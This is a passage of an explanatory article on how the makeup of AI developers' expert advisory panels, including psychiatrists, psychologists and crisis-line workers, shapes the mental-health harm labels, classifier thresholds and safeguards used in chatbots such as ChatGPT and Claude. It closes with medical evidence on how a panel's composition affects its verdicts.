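# How the professions on expert advisory panels shape what AI developers count as harm

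## How does expert advice become a rule about risky behaviour?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their users are in distress. These users mention suicide, describe a plot against them, or say that they have nobody else to talk to. By September 2026 more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so even a rare kind of distress appears in many conversations. The company has to decide which of these conversations need special handling and how to respond, for example by giving a helpline number, refusing to answer, or sending a message to a parent.

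Every rule about risky behaviour rests on a harm label, which is a company's judgement that a kind of user behaviour or model response counts as risky or harmful. Developers take outside advice on these judgements from psychiatrists, psychologists, paediatric specialists, crisis-line organisations and sometimes clergy. These professions learn to look for different things. A crisis-line worker listens for signs that a caller may die tonight, while a child development specialist may worry more about how a fourteen-year-old spends the next two years. How much a company's choice of advisers matters depends on how it applies their advice to the product, through written guides, scoring scales, small detection models and a few numbers.

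### Four kinds of advisory panel

The term advisory panel covers any group of outside experts a company consults. There are four kinds, and they affect the product at different points.

A standing council meets repeatedly and comments on policies and plans. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has members from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). The council only advises OpenAI, which wrote when announcing it, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

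Members of a rater pool write ideal answers and score the chatbot's responses, often hundreds of them, but seldom discuss the policy as a whole. OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, works mostly this way.

Partner organisations provide services or knowledge that the company lacks. ThroughLine, which runs a directory of crisis helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the helpline numbers that Claude's users see. Anthropic also works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. The American Psychological Association plays a similar role for OpenAI on products for teenagers.

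The last kind is the one-off meeting, where a company hears from a group of people on one subject and neither side has any further obligation to the other.

Council members can in principle ask why a category exists, while raters usually cannot. But raters' scores go straight into the tests that a model has to pass, so a profession may have considerable influence without a seat on the council. A seat may also bring less influence than the announcement suggests.

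### One harm label, from definition to product

Suicide and self-harm is the label with the longest public record. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. That rule governed the models' responses, and the company began searching for users at risk only later. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

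OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach, mitigate the risk, then keep measuring and iterate.

Defining means mapping out types of potential harm. OpenAI settled on three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, its term for attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI said it chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It gave depression no area of its own because the existing work on suicide already covered its most acute form. That decision is defensible, but it means that none of the three areas explicitly covers a user who is severely depressed but not suicidal.

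For each area the company writes a taxonomy, a guide that sorts conversations into kinds of harm and describes good and bad responses to each. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, has to distinguish healthy use from exclusive attachment.

The second step is measurement, and OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025:

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
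| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, and only the second of the two suicide figures includes implicit signs. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, reported more than 900 million users but gave no new rates. If the 2025 rates still held at one billion users, the numbers would be about 700,000 and 1.5 million, but OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its taxonomies.

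epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study in which McBain and colleagues ran a single classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When they counted only identifiable people seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of the conversations qualified, but when they counted any conversation with mental health content, 4.90% did. The broader definition gave a count 23 times as high for the same conversations. The exact percentages are uncertain, because about a third of the conversations the classifier flagged in a hand-coded check were errors, and the users had all chosen to make their chats public. The gap between the two definitions is still far too large for these limitations to explain.

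OpenAI explicitly mentions outside experts only in the third step, validation, where they review definitions and policies it has already drafted. The company reported that the clinicians it consulted "validated our areas of focus", referring to the choice of the three areas. Reviewers can object to a draft, but they are less likely to propose a fourth area, so the agenda may be set before a panel meets.

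The real sequence was probably messier than the five steps OpenAI published. The company was already working with more than 90 physicians in August 2025, two months before it published them, and it lists "high-level guidance" among the things its clinicians provided. Still, a similar division of labour appears in the next year's work. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company had focused on acute scenarios (suicide, self-harm and harm to others), and that psychiatrists and psychologists had helped to inform how the system should work within them.

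Expert advice enters the model during mitigation. Clinicians write ideal answers to difficult prompts, and engineers use such material in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Clinicians also score responses, and to do so consistently they need a rubric, a scale that describes what earns each score. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that the technical reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now include HealthBench results. The judgement of physicians whom one company recruited can therefore become a target for its competitors.

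OpenAI put the updated model into ChatGPT on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Clinicians who rated 630 responses about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. An automated test on the same topic scored the new model 91% compliant, against 77% for the August version of GPT-5. The two results have different baselines, so they can't be combined into one measure of progress. The automated score also measures compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomy, so a model can score well even if the taxonomy draws a line in the wrong place. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on that, though the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

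Developers also need a way to detect conversations that match a harm label. They use a classifier, a small model that scans conversations and flags matches. Anthropic's looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. A flag can have heavier consequences at OpenAI. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. If OpenAI's automated system detects talk of self-harm that indicates a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, within an hour if possible. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that contains no part of the conversation.

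### Where the threshold falls

A classifier can only estimate the probability of harm, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a conversation or starts a safeguard. Flagging a person who is not at risk is a false alarm, and failing to flag a person who is at risk is a miss.

An invented example shows how the errors trade off when the harm is rare. Take 10,000 users, of whom 7 are in a psychotic or manic crisis, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

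- 90% of 7 is about 6 correct flags, with about 1 person missed.
- 1% of the remaining 9,993 is about 100 false alarms.

So a classifier that sounds very accurate is wrong about 94% of the people it flags. Across 800 million users, it would wrongly flag around 8 million people every week. In a footnote, OpenAI compared the same problem in its real system to screening for rare diseases, and said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

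How many are tolerable? Statistics alone can't answer that, because the answer depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a given user is in crisis. Leaving the user alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

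**flag if p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)**

This reasoning is well established in medicine, where *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. It also works in reverse, from a threshold to the relative harm it implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

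In the example, a user flagged by the invented classifier has about a 6% chance of being in crisis. One adviser might think a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, so her threshold for acting is 1/101, or about 1%. Another might think a miss is 5 times worse, so his threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The first adviser would act on every flag and the second on none. They would still differ if both accepted all the numbers, so more data about the classifier would not settle the disagreement.

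The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, but *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds stop guaranteeing error rates when a classifier's estimates are poorly calibrated. OpenAI reported a version of this problem in August 2025, saying that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response. The rule also offers only two options, flagging or not flagging. Human review adds a third, so a company can set a low threshold for sending a case to a reviewer and a much higher one for contacting anyone outside the company.

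The companies do not publish how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm, at least not in their announcements of these features, but they sometimes reveal which error they would rather make. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it would alert parents to signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm. It conceded that some alerts would be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Clinicians and specialists in adolescence helped design the alerts, but there is no public record of how they weighed the two errors.

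### Four routes by which a profession can matter

A profession might influence the threshold rule at four points. Somebody must name the harm whose probability is p, decide which signs raise or lower p, judge which of the two errors is worse, and choose the action that "flag" stands for.

Expert advice can first influence which categories of risk the rules cover. In August 2025 OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and excitedly announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger and might have played along, because its early safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. Lowering the threshold for self-harm would not have helped, since the user had expressed no wish to hurt himself. A psychiatrist would probably think of mania at once. Such gaps are hard to find from inside a company because nobody counts the misses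 in a category that doesn't exist. OpenAI has since extended its list, adding parental notifications related to eating disorders when it launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026.

Experts also shape rules by helping to decide what counts as evidence of risk. A remark that means little on its own may mean a great deal after three weeks of similar remarks. OpenAI's system now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. Experts in suicide prevention and forensic psychology helped inform when the system should write one, how much history may be relevant and for how long. Fiction is also hard to judge, because a story about suicide may or may not be a sign of risk. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still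 sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how the choice of evidence can affect a conclusion about risk. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, inferred that the system responds to accumulated history and not to the severity of what a teenager writes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters, reported a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that account links can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some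 of the accounts had been linked for long enough. If so, OpenAI's reply explains only part of the result, but a dozen or so accounts are too few to show how much history and severity each affect alerts.

Third, experts influence a rule through how they weigh missed warnings against false alarms. A psychiatrist who has lost patients after a missed warning may consider a miss about 100 times worse than a false alarm. A counsellor whose young clients stop talking once an adult calls their parents may put the ratio far lower, and each would be drawing on real experience. Companies can at least measure both errors. In Anthropic's tests on single messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of those that showed clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In longer conversations, where intent is often less clear, the same model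 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios.

Finally, professions can differ over what response is right, and this affects the threshold, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. An unneeded helpline banner briefly irritates a novelist. An unneeded message to a parent may do a teenager much more harm, and a police visit more still. In August 2025 OpenAI's reviewers could refer an imminent threat against another person to law enforcement, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy. A month later, when it introduced the alerts for parents, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

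## Whom do AI developers consult, and which professions are missing?

Of seven large chatbot developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character.AI and xAI), only OpenAI appears to have named the members of a panel on chatbots and well-being. The others give a headcount, a list of institutions or a phrase such as "clinical experts". The table shows what was public about each company by late 2026.

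| Company and body | Date | Professions | Task | Power | Advice published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | October 2025 | Psychology, neuroscience, computing, public health | Help define healthy use; comment on safeguards | Advises; OpenAI decides | No |
| OpenAI: Global Physician Network | Since about 2024 | Physicians and psychologists | Write ideal answers; score responses | Work feeds into training and tests | Only combined results |
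| OpenAI: American Psychological Association | 2026 | Psychology | Advise on young users and on alerts to trusted contacts | Advises | Guides for families and clinicians planned |
| Anthropic: in-house experts | Late 2025 | Not stated | Help decide how Claude should behave | Staff of the company | No |
| Anthropic: ThroughLine | Late 2025 | Crisis support | Supply helplines; explain good crisis response | Service partner | No |
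| Anthropic: International Association for Suicide Prevention | Late 2025 | Clinicians, researchers, people with lived experience | Guidance on conversations about suicide | Advises | No |
| Meta: AI Wellbeing Expert Council | April 2026 | Suicide prevention, youth, body image, AI ethics | Feedback on AI products for teenagers | Advises | No |
| Google: in-house clinicians; no named panel for Gemini | April 2026 | "Clinical experts" | Help design crisis features | Staff; outside role unclear | No |
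| Microsoft: Copilot Health panel | Launch of Copilot Health | Physicians | Clinical guidance; safety feedback | Advises | No |
| Character.AI | – | No panel named | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | No panel public | – | – | – |

No company says any of these bodies can block a release. The council has disagreed with OpenAI, notably over erotic chat, but it has no published minutes or reports that would let outsiders follow such a disagreement.

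### OpenAI's council has lost two members

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members of the council at its launch in October 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI's page named six of them and no new members.

| Member | Background | Still listed in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Young people's use of social media; Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard | Yes |
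| Mathilde Cerioli | Cognitive neuroscience and child development; the nonprofit everyone.AI | Yes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Computing and mental health; Georgia Tech | Yes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Psychology; Hunter College, and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Mental health technology; Stanford | No |
| David Mohr | Technology for treating depression and anxiety; Northwestern | Yes |
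| Andrew Przybylski | Human behaviour and technology; Oxford | No |
| Robert Ross | Public health and philanthropy; began as a paediatrician | Yes |

Johansen seems to have joined OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI did not mention the council, but the name and field match. Stanford HAI's profile *Sara Johansen* describes a director of clinical innovation at a Stanford mental health technology laboratory who tried to bring clinicians and technology developers together. If she is the same person, she may well have more influence now than she had as one of eight advisers, though she can no longer give the company an outsider's opinion.

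Przybylski's departure is harder to explain because neither he nor OpenAI seems to have given a reason for it. His profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still listed him as a member in January 2026.

These two departures may have left the council without a psychiatrist. OpenAI said it had looked for experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction when it turned its informal consultations into a council. Yet none of the six remaining members' biographies mentions psychiatry, and the only physician among them, Ross, moved from paediatrics into public health and philanthropy. If the council had a psychiatrist at its launch, it was probably Johansen.

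Przybylski's views also added variety to the council. In his research, he questions the common assumptions that young people's mental health is in steep decline and that digital technology is the cause. Without him, the council may be readier to see heavy chatbot use as harmful, although its mix of professions has hardly changed. Counting professions misses such differences. Two psychologists who read the evidence on screen time differently could disagree more about a teenager's chatbot habit than a psychologist and a paediatrician would.

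Most of the six members who remain study how technology affects people, or build technology meant to help them. Their biographies mention emotional well-being, child development, social media and digital treatments. This knowledge is useful for judging harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance, but less directly useful for deciding what a chatbot should tell a user who hears voices. The membership fits the council's original job. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) asked the council to develop a vision of how AI can support people's well-being and "help them thrive", to help define and measure well-being, and to help set priorities for future safeguards.

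Some of its early work was more concrete. While developing parental controls, OpenAI asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents of a teenager who appeared to be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback helped shape the tone of the messages. The members therefore had influence over the wording and order of the features, but OpenAI had already decided to build them.

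### Physicians and psychologists do the scoring

OpenAI's Global Physician Network began with a purpose other than judging conversations about mental health. By September 2025 the company had worked with these physicians for about a year, partly on its HealthBench test. It already had a large pool of doctors when it needed people to judge those conversations, which may explain why the network is so medical. A company starting from scratch to study emotional reliance might also have hired social workers, family therapists or teachers.

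OpenAI has described the network's size in several ways:

- In September 2025 it had more than 250 physicians, of whom more than 90 had contributed to work on mental health. They included psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners.
- In October 2025 it had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them had recently worked on mental health. OpenAI described this group as psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners.
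- In May 2026 it had more than 260 licensed physicians.
- In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of working with more than 260 "mental health experts", without mentioning the network by name.

The number working on mental health almost doubled in eight weeks in 2025, but the later count also included psychologists, so part of the growth may come from the broader definition. The last two figures are also hard to compare. If they count the same people, OpenAI called the general practitioners among them licensed physicians in May and mental health experts in August. OpenAI has never published how many members belong to each profession. A pool of 170 with 20 psychiatrists and 100 general practitioners might judge a manic user differently from a pool with those two numbers reversed.

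The scoring drew on fewer professions than the network did. OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses when it tested the October 2025 model: 677 on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 630 on suicide and self-harm, and 507 on emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists are an obvious choice for the first set. Emotional reliance is less clearly a clinical matter, because it concerns friendships, family duties and how people spend their evenings, but the same two professions judged those responses. They found 42% fewer undesired answers about emotional reliance from the new model than from GPT-4o. Youth workers or parents might have agreed, but OpenAI reports no scores from either group.

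The American Psychological Association connects OpenAI with more psychologists and with some people outside the profession. Earlier in 2026, the two held a meeting for mental health organisations, researchers, clinicians, educators and youth representatives. They plan further meetings with teenagers, families and school psychologists, and materials that would teach clinicians to recognise overreliance on AI. OpenAI may therefore influence psychologists too. It made emotional reliance one of its harm labels in 2025, and psychologists outside the company may soon learn to look for something similar in their clients, partly from guidance OpenAI helped produce.

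### The missing suicide-prevention specialist

One criticism of the council at its launch was that it had no specialist in suicide prevention. The six biographies on OpenAI's page support this, since none mentions suicide. Johansen's and Przybylski's university profiles describe broader work on technology and mental health. The members do know something about the subject. Mohr, for example, studies treatments for depression, and anyone in that field has to think about suicide. But nobody on the council seems to have been there chiefly to represent suicide prevention.

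Judging by its public account, OpenAI never meant the council to cover everything. When it named the members, it said that a group of clinicians and researchers from the physician network, in fields including crisis intervention, was also working on the model's behaviour and policies. In September it had described the council and the network as complementary, with the network providing medical depth and the council providing breadth of perspective.

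This answer is fair for the scoring of responses, which the network does, but weaker for the council's own work. OpenAI asked council members whether and how to alert a parent to a teenager's distress, which is partly a question about suicide prevention. Clinicians and specialists in adolescence also helped with the alerts, so suicide-prevention experts may have been involved. By May 2026 OpenAI was seeking their advice more openly, and said that organisations specialising in mental health and suicide prevention had guided Trusted Contact, the feature that can notify a friend or relative of an adult user.

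In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances interviewed one such specialist, Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity and has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside belongs to a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience (first-hand knowledge of a condition, disability or crisis) that wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies in 2025. She welcomed OpenAI's parental controls and its plans to predict users' ages, but said these steps were not nearly enough.

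Some of the coalition's advice would make chatbots stricter. It said chatbots should tell users that they are machines whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and should consistently direct the user to trusted people and crisis lines. Whiteside added that chatbots must never give advice on suicide methods, since keeping people away from their preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention. Most suicidal crises are brief, according to the letter, so a chatbot that gets a user through ten minutes may help a great deal.

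Other parts of the advice point towards restraint. The coalition asked companies to avoid "carceral responses", such as police visits and forced detention. Whiteside wants the chatbot to judge urgency first and to treat a person planning to act today differently from someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go. She also suggested that it share stories from people who have survived suicidal thoughts, which many safety teams would hesitate to allow. A suicide-prevention specialist on the council might therefore have supported a low threshold for offering a helpline and a very high one for sending the police, and would not simply have pushed OpenAI to flag more people.

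Frances dismissed all the company's efforts as "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety". He offered no evidence about how the council works, and he wrote only a month after OpenAI named its members. Whiteside's proposals are a better guide to what the council lacked because they concern specific responses that a company could adopt or reject.

### What the other developers have made public

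Meta has the kind of expertise that OpenAI's council lacks. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which combines members of Meta's older advisory groups on suicide and self-harm, young people, and body image with new experts in responsible and ethical AI. Meta named some of the new members' institutions, including the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the University of Michigan, but none of the members.

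The older suicide and self-harm group is easier to examine because Meta's undated page *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* lists 24 people. At least eleven come from organisations that run crisis lines or helplines, such as the Samaritans in three countries and Kids Help Phone in Canada. Only ten have the title "Dr". The group probably has far more experience of talking to people in danger than OpenAI's professors do. Meta has not made public how many of the 24 now advise on chatbots.

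The new council's first known task was a feature that shows parents the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. Parents see a category such as mental health, even when the chatbot declined to respond. The feature leaves parents to decide whether a topic is worrying and does not label any teenager as at risk. Meta also gives parents conversation openers it developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center. Meta was working on separate alerts for suicide and self-harm, but it has not said what the council thought about when to send them.

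Anthropic names organisations it consults but no individuals. It says that in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations, but does not give their professions. ThroughLine has supplied helplines and advised Anthropic on responding empathetically to people in crisis. Anthropic names no organisation devoted to children in its account, perhaps because Claude's users must be at least 18, but it has joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which promotes online safety for children and families.

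Most of the clinical expertise that Google shows publicly is in-house. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a crisis feature for the Gemini chatbot, which Google developed with unnamed clinical experts. Megan Jones Bell is Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, and Laurie Richardson leads its trust and safety work. The update also describes protections that stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors or using language that simulates intimacy. These protections involve judgements about emotional reliance, but Google does not say whether child psychologists, parents or its own engineers made them.

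Google has outside advisers elsewhere. It credits YouTube's Youth and Families Advisory Committee with helping to identify videos that may be harmless when watched once but a problem for some teenagers who watch many similar ones. OpenAI's safety summaries are based on a similar idea. Przybylski's Oxford profile also mentions a "Google Expert Advisory on Youth & Tech". It is unclear whether either group advises on Gemini, but Przybylski's membership shows that one academic can advise two competitors at once.

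Microsoft's panel is entirely medical. Its *Introducing Copilot Health* reports more than 230 physicians from more than 24 countries, and another Microsoft count gives more than 250. Microsoft also consulted consumer groups, including AARP, which represents older Americans, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*. But Copilot Health keeps its conversations separate from those in the general Copilot chatbot. A lonely or frightened person could easily be using the general chatbot, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a well-being panel for it.

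Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred teenagers from open-ended chat in late 2025. The company promised to keep working with "safety experts, regulators, and other stakeholders", K-12 Dive reported. It also planned an independent AI safety laboratory. Neither commitment specifies a profession. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has no publicly known comparable body. Both companies may consult experts privately, and unannounced advisers can be as useful as famous ones, but outsiders cannot tell whose idea of harm the products reflect.

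### Who is absent

OpenAI's page describes none of the six current council members as a social worker, nurse, member of the clergy or disability advocate, or as someone with lived experience of a mental health crisis. The public descriptions of Johansen and Przybylski do not place them in any of these groups either, so the count is zero out of eight for each group.

Meta's 24 suicide and self-harm advisers can't be counted in the same way, because the company lists their employers but rarely their professions. Crisis lines employ social workers and often people who have been through a crisis themselves, so some of the 24 may belong to both groups. OpenAI's zeros may also be undercounts, because a professor who has had depression may prefer not to mention it in a corporate biography. Whiteside, a clinician who has survived suicidal thoughts, would have counted only as a psychologist if she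 hadn't disclosed them.

OpenAI's physician network is unlikely to include nurses or social workers, since OpenAI describes its members as physicians and psychologists. Clergy seem to take part only through occasional meetings, such as those Anthropic has held with religious groups.

No panel in the table includes a disability organisation, as far as the companies' descriptions show. AARP comes closest, since many older people have disabilities, but it represents an age group. A disabled user who relies on a chatbot for hours each day because typing is easier than travelling or talking may look emotionally dependent to a rater who has never worked with such users. To object to that label, a panel member would have to know that this pattern is common.

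Lived experience is better represented, though companies use the term loosely. The International Association for Suicide Prevention connects Anthropic with people who have coped with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI promises to draw on the lived experience of parents, caregivers, teachers and young people in its work with the American Psychological Association. Their views are important, but a parent who worries about a child's chatbot use does not have the same knowledge as someone who has been through psychosis.

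### How companies choose their advisers

OpenAI first announced the council on 2 September 2025, a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. On 11 September the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots, and OpenAI named the council's members a month later. This pressure may well have hurried the announcement, but it does not explain the membership. OpenAI had begun consulting many of the members informally earlier in 2025, and if the lawsuit had guided its choices, it would have invited a suicide-prevention specialist first.

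The legal pressure has grown since then. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* discusses Google's April update in the context of AI lawsuits. Character.AI acknowledged questions from regulators and recent news reports when it restricted teenagers' use of its service. A panel of respected experts can also serve as evidence that a company took care. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer advisers whose credentials a judge or journalist will recognise at once, which favours professors and physicians over peer-support workers. No company has said that it chooses advisers on this basis.

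Companies mostly recruit from networks they already have. OpenAI turned informal contacts into a council and extended a pool of doctors from general health questions to mental health. Meta built its AI panel from groups that had advised it on social media. Neither described an open call for applicants. This method is quick and brings in people who understand the company's products, but it also carries old priorities into new work. For example, Meta's chatbot council knows about body image because Instagram had already faced that problem. OpenAI has tried to fill gaps in its network. In September 2025 it was adding specialists in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health, eleven months before it introduced parental notifications about eating disorders. The timing is consistent with the idea that new experts bring new categories of harm, but OpenAI may equally have recruited the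 specialists because it had already decided to work on eating disorders.

Developers can also reach people through partner organisations, which can choose whom to involve. A company looking for individual experts searches for publications and job titles, while a professional body or charity already knows patients, families and volunteers who have neither. This is probably why Anthropic's contact with survivors of suicidal thoughts came through the International Association for Suicide Prevention, and why young people met OpenAI at an event it held with the American Psychological Association.

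When OpenAI introduced the council, it did not say whether it pays the members or what they may disclose about their work. Przybylski's Oxford profile lists his roles at OpenAI and Google, followed by a statement that he "donates any profits to charity". This suggests that such work can be paid, but does not establish that either company paid him. Funding can also reach the organisations that advisers come from. When Google announced Gemini's new crisis feature, it also promised $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines around the world through its philanthropic arm, Google.org. The hotlines need the money, and nothing suggests that Google attached conditions to it. But a hotline director who thought Gemini was sending the wrong people to her service would have to criticise a possible funder to say so.

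## Do panels of different professions judge the same case differently?

The gaps in the developers' panels matter only if the missing professions would judge the same conversations differently. No developer appears to have published a test of this. Medical researchers have tested a similar question since the 1980s, because panels of doctors help write guidelines on who should have an operation or a drug. The researchers gave the same written cases to panels with different members and compared their verdicts.

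### How nine scores become one verdict

Many of these studies use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. The research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to judge treatments for the many kinds of patient that clinical trials do not cover. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. Researchers review the evidence and write from about 200 to more than 3,000 cases, each describing a type of patient by symptoms, medical history and test results. They then recruit a panel, usually of nine people.

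Members first score every case individually. A score of 1 means the harms of the treatment greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the opposite. A 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the member can't judge. Members ignore cost. The panel then meets for a day or two, and each member receives a sheet showing their own scores and the spread of the panel's scores. They discuss the cases they disagreed on, then individually score the full list again. The moderator does not push them towards a consensus.

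The verdict on each case depends on the median, the middle of the nine scores when ranked. A treatment counts as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if at least three members score a case 1 to 3 and at least three score it 7 to 9, the panel is split, and the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median.

An invented example shows how much can depend on who fills one seat. Five members of profession A give a treatment 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and four members of profession B give it 3, 3, 4 and 4. The organisers then replace one of the profession A members who gave it a 7 with a fifth member of profession B, who gives it a 4.

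| Panel | Scores in order | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five A, four B | 3, 3, 4, 4, **7**, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Four A, five B | 3, 3, 4, 4, **4**, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 4 | Uncertain |

The verdict is different, even though nobody has changed their mind and the average score has fallen only from 5.7 to 5.3. Using the median keeps a single eccentric member from swaying the result, but when the scores of two professions form separate clusters, the median falls within the larger cluster.

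The smaller group can still sometimes change the verdict through the exception for split panels. Only two members of the first panel scored 3 or lower, so it did not count as split. If one of the B members had given a 3 instead of a 4, the median would have stayed at 7 but the verdict would have become "uncertain".

The rule for combining panellists' scores can matter as much as who is on the panel. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* (Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo, 2021) reports 14 panellists' scores for 53 recommendations on how researchers should obtain consent from people who join clinical studies. The panel included five patient representatives, along with investigators, ethicists, a regulator and people from the drug industry. For a recommendation to count as appropriate, the organisers required panellists to agree on it, whereas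 the usual rule requires only that they not be split. Eleven recommendations were uncertain under the stricter rule, but the same scores would have made all 53 appropriate under the usual one.

Other panels don't use scores. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, whose members met behind closed doors until they agreed on a statement. Coulter and colleagues think that a few members can dominate such panels more easily, and that the panels often settle on whatever everybody can accept. OpenAI has not explained how it combines the opinions of its council members, so outsiders can't tell whether a lone dissenter on the council has any effect.

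### Specialists favour the treatments they provide

The clearest finding from medicine is that doctors rate a procedure more highly if they perform it. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) collects three studies in which a single-specialty panel and a mixed panel judged the same cases.

| Procedure | Specialist panel | Rated appropriate (specialist / mixed) | Rated inappropriate (specialist / mixed) |
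|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | Surgeons | 29% / 13% | 27% / 50% |
| Carotid endarterectomy (clearing a blocked neck artery) | Surgeons | 24% / 14% | 61% / 70% |
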